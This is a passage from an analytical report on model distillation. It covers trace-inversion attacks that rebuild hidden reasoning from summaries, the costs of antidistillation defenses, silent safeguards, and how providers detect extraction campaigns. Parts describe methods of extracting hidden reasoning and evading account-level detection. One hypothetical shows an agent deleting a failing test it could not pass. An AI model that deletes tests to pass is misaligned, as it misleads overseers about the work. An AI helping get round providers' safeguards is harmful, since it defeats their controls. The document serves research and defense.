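The students' scores are more informative. Both students, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on 10,000 examples. JEEBench has mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. In the table, the score without R1 is the higher of the student's starting score and its score after training on R1-Weak's own traces. The last column is the recovered share $R$ when the inverter had summaries.

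| Student and test | Without R1 | Rebuilt from answers | Rebuilt with summaries | R1's real traces | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, JEEBench | 28.3% | 29.7% | 36.3% | 43.7% | 52% |
| Llama, JEEBench | 16.6% | 16.3% | 24.2% | 23.8% | 106% |
| Llama, MATH500 | 48.8% | 44.8% | 50.2% | 59.6% | 13% |
| Qwen, LiveCodeBench | 28.9% | 26.2% | 30.9% | 33.2% | 47% |

The two remaining combinations can't measure recovery. R1's real traces improved Qwen on MATH500 by only 1 point and made Llama worse on LiveCodeBench.

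With summaries, the students recovered about half of the gain or more in three of four cases, though the individual shares are rough estimates because each test has only a few hundred problems. Without summaries, three of the four students did worse than they would have without R1, and the fourth gained only 1.4 points.

Training Qwen directly on R1's answers lowered its MATH500 score from 71.2% to 61.0%, a loss a rival could avoid by not training on them. Zhang and colleagues say inversion without summaries is still effective because it beats this training. Measured against the best alternative, however, nearly all the useful information in this experiment came from the summaries, so a provider could have blocked the attack by returning only answers.

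### Rebuilding the reasoning of GPT-5.4 mini

Zhang and colleagues then attacked GPT-5.4 mini, whose reasoning really is hidden. Its summaries have a median length of about 592 tokens, roughly a quarter as long as its reasoning. Collecting 10,000 answers and summaries cost $173.

| Training text | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench | Qwen, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1% | 71.2% | 16.6% | 28.3% |
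| GPT's answers | 13.0% | 68.4% | 6.3% | 27.6% |
| GPT's summaries and answers | 16.4% | 19.8% | 5.5% | 1.6% |
| R1-Weak's own traces | 48.8% | 63.2% | 11.3% | 19.7% |
| Rebuilt, inverter trained on R1-Weak | 48.3% | 73.2% | 16.8% | 31.6% |
| R1's own traces | 59.6% | 72.2% | 23.8% | 43.7% |
| Rebuilt, inverter trained on R1 | 52.4% | 76.0% | 19.9% | 43.7% |

The paper highlights two comparisons. Llama scored 52.4% on MATH500 when trained on rebuilt traces and 16.4% when trained on GPT's summaries and answers, a difference of 36 points. Qwen scored 31.6% on JEEBench when trained on traces rebuilt by the weaker inverter and 19.7% when trained on R1-Weak's own traces, a difference of about 12 points.

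Both comparisons measure gains against a student that training on summaries had made worse. Llama scored 42.1% on MATH500 before any training, so the rebuilt traces improved it by about 10 points, and the other 26 points of the gain only reversed the harm from the summaries. That harm was probably to the format of the answers. JEEBench includes many multiple-choice questions, and Qwen's 1.6% is below what guessing would achieve, so it had probably stopped giving answers in a form the scoring program could read. Qwen's gain on JEEBench shrinks from 12 points to 3.3 when measured from its starting score, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

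The open model, R1, may also have supplied much of the improvement. Llama scored 59.6% on MATH500 after training on R1's own traces, but 52.4% after training on traces that an R1-trained inverter had rebuilt from GPT-5.4 mini's outputs. R1's own traces also worked better for Llama on JEEBench, so a rival training Llama would have done better to use them and ignore GPT-5.4 mini. Qwen scored 43.7% on JEEBench with either set of traces, and did 3.8 points better on MATH500 with the rebuilt ones.

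This isn't surprising, because R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests and had little to learn from it. Zhang and colleagues expect inversion to be most useful when the closed model is far ahead of any open one. The experiments with R1-Weak imitate that situation, but even there the result is too weak to interest a rival. R1-Weak scores 81.4% on MATH500 and 32.6% on JEEBench, slightly ahead of the Qwen model it helped to train, even though it is free and has less than a quarter of Qwen's parameters.

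More queries did help. With the R1-trained inverter and 15,000 queries, Qwen reached 80.8% on MATH500 and 44.5% on JEEBench. A comparison with the same number of R1's own traces would show whether that gain came from GPT-5.4 mini's outputs or simply from more training.

### Reasoning written toward a known answer

Rebuilt traces may also be weaker because the model that writes them is given the answer in advance. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect using two sets of traces that Qwen3-8B wrote for the same 935 mathematics problems. For one set, the model was given only the problem, and for the other, it was also given the correct answer and had to write reasoning that led to it. The researchers kept only traces with correct answers and trained a copy of the model on each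 set.

The student trained on traces written without seeing the answer scored 95.1% on MATH-500, while the student trained on traces written toward a known answer scored 78.9%. On AIME problems, the gap was 27 points. Traces written toward a known answer tended to state it early and then justify it. A student that learns this habit has no answer to justify on a new problem, and the student trained on these traces more often failed to finish its reasoning.

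Most of the harm came from the instruction to work toward the answer. When the answer was visible but the instruction was neutral, the student lost only about one point. An inverter may therefore avoid most of the damage, because it learns by imitating traces from a model that didn't know the answer when it wrote them. Zhang and colleagues could check this by measuring how early the answer appears in their rebuilt traces. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) found a milder version of the same problem. Students got worse when every training example was a model's explanation of an answer it had been given, but improved when such explanations replaced only the teacher's failed attempts.

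Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% before this training, so its score could fall a lot, as could that of a serious rival's student. Zhang and colleagues' students were much weaker, so their results don't rule out that rebuilt traces would hold back a strong student.

### Rebuilding traces without a trained inverter

Javaheri and colleagues used a simpler method. They gave the summary and answer to an ordinary small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and had it write out the full solution. They trained a Llama-3.2-3B student on these solutions, then trained it further with RL.

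They first tested this on an open teacher, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from their other experiments. A smaller Qwen model wrote the summaries. The table averages the two harder tests, Minerva Math and MATH500, and gives GSM8K separately.

| Training text | Harder tests, before RL | Harder tests, after RL | GSM8K, before RL | GSM8K, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 2.9% | 16.1% | 0.8% | 40.7% |
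| Full traces | 13.1% | 21.5% | 33.4% | 48.7% |
| Rebuilt traces | 10.4% | 21.8% | 24.0% | 36.7% |

Before RL, training on rebuilt traces worked clearly less well than training on full ones. After RL, the student trained on rebuilt traces had recovered the whole gain on the harder tests, which would make sense if a rough account of the teacher's methods is enough for RL to build on. But on GSM8K it did worse than a student trained without distillation. Averaged over all three tests, it recovered only 39% of the gain.

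Javaheri and colleagues base their conclusion on the harder tests because a distiller wants help with problems its own model can't solve. That is reasonable, and a second round of distillation and RL on harder questions repaired the loss on GSM8K. But it also opened a gap on the harder tests, where the student trained on full traces scored 24.3% and the one trained on rebuilt traces scored 22.1%. The summaries may have left out something that matters more as students improve.

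This study includes a control that Zhang and colleagues' study lacks, in which the small Llama model wrote solutions without seeing any summaries. Training on those solutions gave no benefit after RL, so the improvement on hard problems came from the teacher's summaries and not from the model that expanded them. The effect depended on the student, though, since Qwen2.5 students did no better after RL when they had trained on either full or rebuilt traces.

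### Claude, GPT and Gemini

The researchers repeated the test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For the first two, they also obtained the hidden traces through a weakness they reported to the companies, so they could compare rebuilt traces with real ones. The lengths of more than 99% of the extracted traces matched the token counts the providers had reported.

Before RL, students trained on the real traces averaged 19.4% (Claude) and 19.9% (GPT) over all three tests. After RL, they averaged 29.1% and 28.8%, compared with 24.3% for RL alone. After RL, rebuilt traces gave similar results to the real ones on the harder tests. On GSM8K, rebuilt traces from Claude did better than the real ones, while those from GPT-5 mini and Gemini sometimes slightly lowered the student's accuracy. There were no real Gemini traces to compare with.

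This is direct evidence that summaries from deployed products can replace hidden traces, at least for a 3-billion-parameter student learning mathematics. But two details suggest the test was easy. Claude's hidden traces had a median length of only 175 tokens, about a paragraph, so even a short summary could retain most of the content. And training on the real traces from Claude and GPT-5 mini improved the student no more than training on those from the open 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had brought the student's score to 30.5%. If a student this small can't benefit from whatever makes a commercial model's reasoning better, the experiment can't show whether summaries preserve it.

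### Software tasks and longer reasoning

In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, summarizing Claude's traces lowered a student model's score by 8.6 points on a test of real software problems. OpenAI's student models also did worse with summaries on cybersecurity tasks, even after RL, when they had plenty of tokens to reason with.

These findings are compatible because the companies' students trained on the summaries themselves, while the academic attacks reconstructed the reasoning first. The companies measured how much hiding the reasoning hurts a distiller who doesn't try to reconstruct it, so 8.6 points is closer to an upper limit on the protection than to an estimate of it.

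There are also reasons to expect rebuilding to work less well on software. Working through a large program can take thousands of steps, many of which a summary leaves out. If a model fills each gap correctly 95% of the time, it has a 60% chance of filling 10 gaps without a mistake, but only a 0.6% chance of filling 100. These figures overstate the difficulty, because a trace with some mistakes can still teach a student. But the model filling the gaps also has to understand the task. A small model that can expand the solution to a school problem may not be able to work out why a frontier model abandoned one way of fixing a program and tried another.

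Javaheri and colleagues expect their attack to carry over to agents, which produce many intermediate outputs, often with comments on what they have found and what they will try next. Anthropic has started to shorten these comments too. According to ai.rud.is, Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrases any text of 50 to 500 tokens that Claude Fable 5 writes between tool calls. Anthropic's August risk report described its defenses against distillation as "not yet highly robust" to deliberate attempts to get around them.

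Dropping the summaries would remove most of what trace inversion used in the experiments with R1. But a distiller could still train on the explanations that models usually include in their answers. Heddaya, Roberts and colleagues found in *When Internalization Fails* that the text a teacher writes after it finishes reasoning is a better short training target than a generic summary of the same length. Customers need that text, so a provider can't easily withhold it.

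One experiment could settle most of the disagreement. It would use a strong student and long software tasks, and train copies of the student on different versions of the same teacher's work:

- the answers and visible actions alone;
- the summaries as customers see them;
- traces rebuilt from those summaries;
- the full hidden traces.

Two more copies would provide $S_0$, one trained by RL alone and one trained on traces from the open model that helped with the rebuilding. Researchers would test every copy before and after RL. Anthropic and OpenAI could run this experiment on their own models, and outsiders could run it on a strong open model by treating its traces as hidden, as Zhang and colleagues did with R1.

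If the rebuilt traces closed most of the 8.6-point gap, summaries would slow down only distillers who don't expand them. If the gap remained after RL, hiding the trace would protect the long, difficult work that rivals most want to copy, even though it protects very little in school mathematics.

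## What the defenses cost honest users

Most of the experiments so far count an output as useful if its final answer is correct. That is enough for a customer who can test the result, such as a programmer with a good set of software tests. But a doctor or an auditor may need to check the steps before acting on the answer, and almost everyone cares how long the answer takes and how much it costs. The claim that outputs can stay useful and still be hard to distill is fairly easy to defend if "useful" only means accurate, but harder if people must also be able to follow the reasoning and get it without too long a wait.

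### Slower answers and missing steps

Allouah and colleagues measured how much longer their teacher model took to respond under antidistillation sampling (ADS) and under Product-of-Experts, which mixes the teacher's word probabilities with those of a small proxy model. The last column below adjusts for lost accuracy, assuming that users can recognize a wrong answer and keep asking until they get a right one, and that each attempt is independent.

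| Test | Defense | Time per response | Time per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | ADS | 2.93 × normal | 3.11 × normal |
| GSM8K | Product-of-Experts | 1.64 × | 1.75 × |
| MATH | ADS | 3.85 × | 3.89 × |
| MATH | Product-of-Experts | 2.33 × | 2.40 × |

At the GSM8K rate, an agent that normally spends ten minutes writing would need almost half an hour under ADS, and the provider could serve only about a third as many customers with the same computers. A smaller proxy would reduce the delay, but it might not protect the teacher against a large student.

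Product-of-Experts also reduces accuracy less than ADS when the provider gets the settings wrong. The smaller proxy ruined the teacher's accuracy under ADS, but the teacher still scored 78% with that proxy under Product-of-Experts, without any adjustment.

To find out whether people could still check the reasoning, Allouah and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score traces from 1 to 5. A trace scored 1 if a reader could find no step to check, and 5 if every step was identifiable, relevant and checkable. A 3 meant the main steps were there but some lacked justification, or the reader had to skip a fair amount of irrelevant text. The researchers didn't tell the model which defense had produced a trace, and they instructed it to ignore length and style.

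Product-of-Experts produced more high-scoring traces than ADS on both tests and stayed much closer to the undefended teacher. In one example, a problem about empty airplane seats, the Product-of-Experts trace reached the answer in four short steps. The ADS trace repeated the word "raid", copied the question twice and never solved it. The undefended trace solved the problem but then rechecked the same sums several times. Some readers may therefore prefer the Product-of-Experts text, though it also drops the hesitations that could have shown them where the model was uncertain.

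A human rater scored 30 of the traces without knowing their source, so that the researchers could check the judge. They measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{a,b} (a-b)^2\, O_{ab}}{\sum_{a,b} (a-b)^2\, E_{ab}}$$

Here $O_{ab}$ is the share of traces that the human scored $a$ and the judge scored $b$, and $E_{ab}$ is the share we would expect if the two scores were unrelated. Squaring makes a two-point disagreement count four times as much as a one-point disagreement. The result was 0.76, so the squared disagreement was about a quarter of what chance would give. The two scores differed by 0.4 points on average, and the judge's were only slightly higher. This is reasonable support for the judge, but 30 traces is a small sample, and a third of them came from ADS, whose worst traces are easy to score.

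Measuring only accuracy can miss the loss of a model's reasoning. Ma and colleagues' trace rewriting made the teacher slightly more accurate on GSM8K but cut most of its traces to a few words. Customers would get the right number slightly more often, but they would usually have almost no reasoning to check it with.

### How much accuracy a provider could give up

At the settings in the table, ADS lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 5 points on GSM8K and less than 1 point on MATH. The drop on GSM8K raised the share of wrong answers from 12.8% to 17.9%, an increase of 40%. The same loss would raise a better model's error rate by a larger proportion, doubling it for a model that was right 95% of the time.

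Five points is also a large part of the improvement customers pay for in a new model. An Anthropic executive told Goldman (2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*) that the company's new model scored 10 to 20 points higher than its predecessor or other frontier models. On that estimate, a 5-point loss would cancel a quarter to half of the improvement.

Providers sometimes accept losses of this size. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 compares the same underlying model with and without the safeguards Anthropic added for the public. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding work in a command-line environment, the unrestricted version scored 88.0% and the public one 84.3%. Safety refusals interrupted 20.9% of the public version's attempts, which the older Claude Opus 4.8 then finished. Opus 4.8 scores 82.7% on its own, so the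 safeguards removed 3.7 points of the new model's 5.3-point lead over it.

Anthropic accepted this loss mainly to prevent cyberattacks, not distillation, and it had considered models of this class too dangerous to release without safeguards. The loss was also concentrated, with the two versions only 0.3 points apart on SWE-bench Pro, a test of ordinary software engineering. ADS, by contrast, makes every customer's answers a little worse, even when they ask about nothing sensitive. Anthropic also had little room for a larger loss. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% on Terminal-Bench, and taking 5 points off the unrestricted model's score would have put it below that.

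### What customers lose when providers hide the reasoning

Hiding the trace doesn't change a model's accuracy or speed, so benchmark scores don't reflect the harm to people who need to know why a model did something. O'Shei objects that the trace often contains the first sign of an automated process going wrong, and this objection is strongest for agents. Suppose an agent deletes a failing test. The customer can see the deletion in the record of the agent's actions, but only the reasoning would show whether the agent deleted the test as mistaken or because it couldn't get the code to pass. The customer might read in a summary only that the agent resolved the failure.

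A bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, shows how hard such problems can be to diagnose. According to Anthropic, the tool was supposed to clear old reasoning once after a long pause, but it cleared it on every later turn instead. Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its actions. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic was slow to find the cause, partly because an unrelated change to how it displayed the reasoning had masked the bug.

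Outsiders also use traces to study how models behave. According to *Thinking Depth Regression*, Stella Laurenzo published an analysis of 17,871 blocks of Claude's reasoning and 234,760 tool calls, all from work on a compiler in early 2026. From mid-February, the number of files Claude read for each edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0. Outsiders can still detect changes like this because the figure requires only tool calls, which customers can still record. Laurenzo blamed a hidden change by Anthropic, while an Anthropic employee replied that the company had changed only how the reasoning was displayed. Customers who can't read the reasoning have trouble telling which explanation is right.

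The providers' main reply is that customers don't need the raw text. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers they can still ask Claude for a short explanation, the evidence behind a result or a summary of its actions. That covers many needs, but an explanation written afterwards may leave out the mistake the reader was looking for. The raw text may also be getting less helpful. Anthropic's system card describes Mythos 5's reasoning as denser and heavier in jargon than that of earlier models.

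OpenAI gives a better reason to hide the trace when it argues that a trace reflects the model's reasoning more faithfully if nobody has trained the model to make it presentable. But hiding the trace means that only the provider can monitor it. Anthropic partly addresses this by giving some outsiders access, and the system card includes findings on the model's reasoning from the UK's AI Security Institute. Such access helps answer general questions about a model, but it doesn't help a customer find out why their agent broke something.

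Customers also pay for reasoning they can't see. On some models, Anthropic returns the reasoning block with its text field empty but bills for the reasoning at the same rate.

### Work and charges for developers

Anthropic's preserved thinking, which ties encrypted reasoning to the conversation that produced it, forces some developers to rewrite their software. Anthropic names three common practices that may need changing: shortening a long conversation by summarizing its older parts, inserting reminders into earlier messages, and changing the available tools partway through. Editing the third message of a fifty-message conversation, for example, can invalidate the reasoning attached to every later response.

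Anthropic offers its own features for shortening conversations and changing tools, both still in beta. A developer can also let the API drop the affected reasoning, but Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap because Claude may then use significantly more output tokens. Unedited conversations are cheaper and faster to process, which offsets some of the burden, but developers who had written their own software for these tasks now depend more on Anthropic's.

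The encryption also creates a privacy problem. The reasoning can contain private information, so a company that logs it may be storing personal data it can't read or selectively remove. Tying the reasoning to an account limits who else can use it, but doesn't help the company find out what it has stored.

Users now also pay for some blocked requests. Anthropic charges for a request that it refuses before writing anything if the refusal concerns biology, the development of competing AI models, or an attempt to extract Claude's reasoning. It doesn't charge for such refusals in cybersecurity or other areas. Anthropic says the charges are meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and it chose the categories where it measures few false alarms.

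The charge should cost an attacker far more than an honest user. Suppose each blocked request costs $1 (an invented figure, plausible for a long conversation). A developer with two blocked requests a month pays $2, while an attacker with 50,000 blocked probes pays $50,000. But an honest developer could also pay a lot if their standard prompt triggers the block. Anthropic warns that asking Claude to fill in a scratchpad or "reasoning" field can do this, and developers often request such a field to check the answer. If an automated job sends the prompt thousands of times overnight, the developer could be billed without getting any output. Anthropic doesn't recommend another model for retrying these requests, so the developer has to change the prompt.

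The user may not have written the offending text. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results. Anthropic may not be the only company that charges for refusals. In *Issue*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer complains that Gemini 3.1 Pro bills for requests it rejects on safety grounds, though its predecessor blocked such requests for free.

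### Measures that providers keep from users

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). The programmer alex000kim (2026) read it and found a setting called "fake_tools". When it was on, Anthropic's servers silently added definitions of nonexistent tools to Claude's instructions. A rival recording the traffic would collect these definitions along with the real ones, and a student model trained on the recordings might learn to call tools it would never have.

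Tenki, a company that sells its own AI code reviewer, considers the aim defensible but objects to the method. The false definitions sit in the same instructions that steer the customer's agent, so the agent could in principle try to use one, and the customer doesn't know they are there. Neither Tenki nor alex000kim reports that this happened, and the leaked code doesn't show how many sessions had the setting on. The protection was probably weak anyway. alex000kim estimated that a serious distiller could get around it after about an hour with the source code, and concluded that Anthropic's real protection was probably legal.

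A larger dispute followed in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The model openly blocked suspected distillation, but the first version of its system card also described a hidden safeguard against people using Claude to develop competing frontier models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) preserves the original wording. Claude would still respond to such requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective by altering the prompt, steering its internal activations or adding a small trained component. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and users would not find out when it affected them.

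Within about a day of the release, Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible. It kept the restriction, and affected requests are now either refused or sent to an older model with a notice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, roughly agrees with Anthropic's revised position. He considers the restriction legitimate and the secrecy a serious mistake.

The best argument for secrecy is that a visible block helps attackers. Some automated attacks send slightly different prompts and keep the ones that get through, so attackers can use every notice to tell whether the last change worked. If the model's answer just gets worse, the attacker has to judge its quality each time, which is slower and less reliable. Visibility may also have hurt honest users, because Anthropic warned that they might see more false positives while it refined the new version. One reader of *Thoughts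 on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* was moved to the older model while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper.

Users can't report a silent safeguard's mistakes because they don't know when it has been applied, so the provider loses a main source of information for correcting them. The provider could also widen the safeguard over time without anyone outside noticing. The doubt affects far more than the 0.03% subject to the safeguard, since any researcher in a nearby field who gets a poor answer has to wonder whether it was deliberate. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reports that its author's friends working on AI safety couldn't tell whether the rule covered their research and hesitated to use the model at all.

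It is unclear how well not telling users about the weakened answers would have worked against a determined opponent. One commenter expected a well-funded state to learn to recognize these answers within hours. Another doubted this, because someone who has never seen the model's best work has nothing to compare them with. The author also asks why Anthropic didn't use the method against cyberattacks, where misuse seems more serious.

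The same dispute would arise over any defense that alters text only for suspected distillers, as Ngo and Chattopadhyay propose. Their method works only if suspects don't notice, so a provider couldn't mark the altered responses. A customer wrongly suspected of distilling would pay full price for responses with digressions and false starts, and wouldn't know to complain. Secret alteration therefore needs a more accurate detector than open blocking does, because users can't help correct its errors. A provider could be open about a defense like Product-of-Experts by applying it to everyone and publishing the average loss in quality, and customers could then decide whether the model was still worth buying.

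## Detecting and blocking distillers

A provider can also leave its outputs unchanged and refuse to serve distillers. Honest customers then get normal text at normal speed, and a blocked distiller has no outputs to clean, reweight or build on with RL. But the provider has to identify distillers among its customers before they have collected enough outputs to train on.

### What gives a distiller away

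Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Any business might send that prompt, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

Companies and governments have described the signals only in general terms. Some of the most detailed descriptions are in a September 2026 advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI on Chinese distillation campaigns. The published signals fall into four groups.

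- Links between accounts: Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. IP addresses and other technical data can also connect accounts.
- Unusual usage: the agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with far more use than their price would suggest, and traffic on the scale of a large company.
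- Repetitive content: distillers tend to send many similarly structured prompts about a few valuable skills.
- Attempts to elicit reasoning: DeepSeek, for example, had Claude imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out. OpenAI also checks what its models send to outside tools, O’Shei reports, because hidden reasoning could leak out that way.

Distillers try to make their accounts hard to link to one another. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese laboratories buy access from resellers that spread requests over many accounts and cloud platforms. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests. When Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it. Anthropic has responded by sharing technical indicators with other companies and by more carefully checking who applies for educational,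 security-research and startup accounts, which distillers had often exploited.

### The reported campaigns

Anthropic has published the most figures. The table combines its accusations from February, June and September 2026. The June figures come from Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, and the September figures come from a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

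| Accusation | Company | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | – |
| February | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | hundreds |
| February | MiniMax | over 13 million | – |
| June | Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | about 25,000 |
| September | Alibaba, May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 |

The February campaigns used about 24,000 accounts in total. The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their figures can't be added.

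The June campaign averaged only about 26 exchanges per account per day, which an honest programmer could easily exceed, so a limit on each account would have done little to stop it. The campaign later peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If all 3,500 accounts were active, that was an average of about 850 per account, which is much easier to notice.

Anthropic says it identified the laboratories it named in February with high confidence. Data attached to the requests led it to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched the company's product plans. Anthropic detected that campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax move nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

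In September 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi, of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of the distillation cases involved its most capable class of models. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarizes a report by The Hacker News, adds that the distillers used stolen credit cards and API keys.

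OpenAI had accused DeepSeek much earlier, in January 2025, when it said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had blocked suspicious accounts. In September 2026 OpenAI described another campaign, which began by early July and aimed to extract hidden reasoning. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking its encryption or getting into a database. Google has documented similar activity without naming anyone, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank in Washington.

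The three US agencies name six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (another name for Zhipu). They say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was likely aware of this. They also call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' AI development, which is a much stronger claim than saying the companies distilled these models.

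### The replies and the evidence

The accused companies have said little in public about the details. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September accusation, according to Internazionale's version of the Reuters report (2026). DeepSeek earlier denied that it had deliberately included OpenAI models' answers in its training data, but that denial doesn't address the claim that it collected answers through fraudulent accounts.

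*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China's government has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models. The threat responds to possible sanctions and does not address the evidence of distillation.

Outsiders can't check the central claims because the providers hold the logs. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, favors a strong response, but its paper *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* labels Anthropic's counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the accusations and uses them to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

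The government advisory provides some support, but part of it can't be right as written. Its list of models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both came out after that period. R1 came out in January 2025, before any of the Claude models on the list. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the dates would still be wrong. The accusation could still be true, but the error is a reason not to treat the advisory as a careful account of which model's outputs were used to train which copy.

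The effect of the campaigns is harder to establish than their existence. SCSP compares the best US and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. SCSP acknowledges that these scores can't separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese companies' own engineering. I expect both contributed, but we can't determine the proportion from the exchange counts.

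### What blocking has achieved

In October 2026 Anthropic said its new measures had reduced the number of "reasoning tokens" that distillers extract by a factor of 10 to 100, or about 90 to 99 percent, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

Preserved thinking ties hidden reasoning to its original conversation, and a two-stage classifier blocks attempts to get Claude to reveal it. 许 reports that the classifier's false alarm rate is under 0.1%, close to that of Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic sets tighter usage limits on accounts that make repeated attempts and charges them for blocked requests. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack.

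These bans are evidence against Javaheri and colleagues' suspicion that providers detect campaigns only in hindsight. But at Alibaba's peak rate, a campaign would still collect about 250,000 exchanges in two hours.

Anthropic says it gave up "meaningful revenue" by turning away distillers' requests, which amounted to trillions of tokens. At a hypothetical average price of $5 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $5 million. Distillers are paying customers, so a provider that doesn't try to catch them earns more in the short run and saves the cost of detection.

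OpenAI uses a similar combination of training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. O’Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Six AI models carried out the attacks, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. That is a large improvement, though Nasr and colleagues found that people can succeed where automated attacks fail. OpenAI also bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, often removing whole networks at once.

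A count of bans can mislead because it rises both when a provider catches more distillers and when the same distillers open more accounts. A provider's estimate of how much distillers extract can include only the extraction it knows about. If some distillers have switched to methods that Anthropic can't detect, the true reduction is smaller than the measured one.

### Fewer tokens and lost ability

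*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article on researcher Nathan Lambert's site Interconnects, calls quantity a crude measure of distillation's impact. A 99% cut in reasoning tokens therefore doesn't necessarily reduce a student's gains by 99%. Outputs from a strong teacher sometimes make a student worse, and working out how to use them is a research problem.

Muennighoff and colleagues' s1 experiment illustrates how loosely a student's gain can depend on the number of traces it trains on. The student solved 8 of 30 AIME problems before distillation and 16 after training on all 59,000 traces. With only 1,000 traces, it solved 15 if the researchers had chosen the traces carefully and 11 if they had picked them at random. Cutting the number of traces by about 98% therefore removed one-eighth of the gain in the first case and five-eighths in the second. The s1 researchers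 chose their traces from a large existing collection. A distiller that can extract only a few traces can't do that, but it can choose its questions carefully beforehand.

A large campaign could succeed even if most of its exchanges were blocked. If Anthropic's measures had reduced Alibaba's 151 million exchanges by 99%, about 1.5 million would have remained. Anthropic's threshold for a successful attack is roughly 10,000 transcripts. Not every exchange contained extracted reasoning, but if only 1% of the remaining ones did, that would still be about 15,000 transcripts.

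Distillers can also still train on the answers and summaries they receive. In Anthropic's software experiment, training on summaries instead of full traces lowered the student's score by only 8.6 points. To show how much ability its new measures keep from distillers, Anthropic would have to train one student on what distillers collected before the measures and another on what they can collect now.

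### Why a flag is weak evidence

If distillers are rare enough, a large share of flagged requests will be false alarms even when the false alarm rate is under 0.1%.

Suppose a provider gets a million requests and 1 in 1,000 comes from a distiller (all the figures in this example are invented). Its detector catches 90% of distillers' requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones. It will flag 900 of the 1,000 requests from distillers and 999 of the 999,000 from honest customers. The chance that a flagged request comes from a distiller is then

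$$\frac{900}{900 + 999} \approx 47\%$$

so slightly more than half of the flagged requests are honest. If 1 request in 100 came from a distiller, the figure would be about 90%, and at 1 in 10,000 it would be about 8%.

Whether it is acceptable to flag one honest request in a thousand depends on what the provider does next. Refusing the request is a small nuisance, especially if the customer can rephrase it. Closing the account would be far worse. An honest customer who sends 100 requests has about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one false alarm, so a provider that banned people for a single flag would lose a lot of customers.

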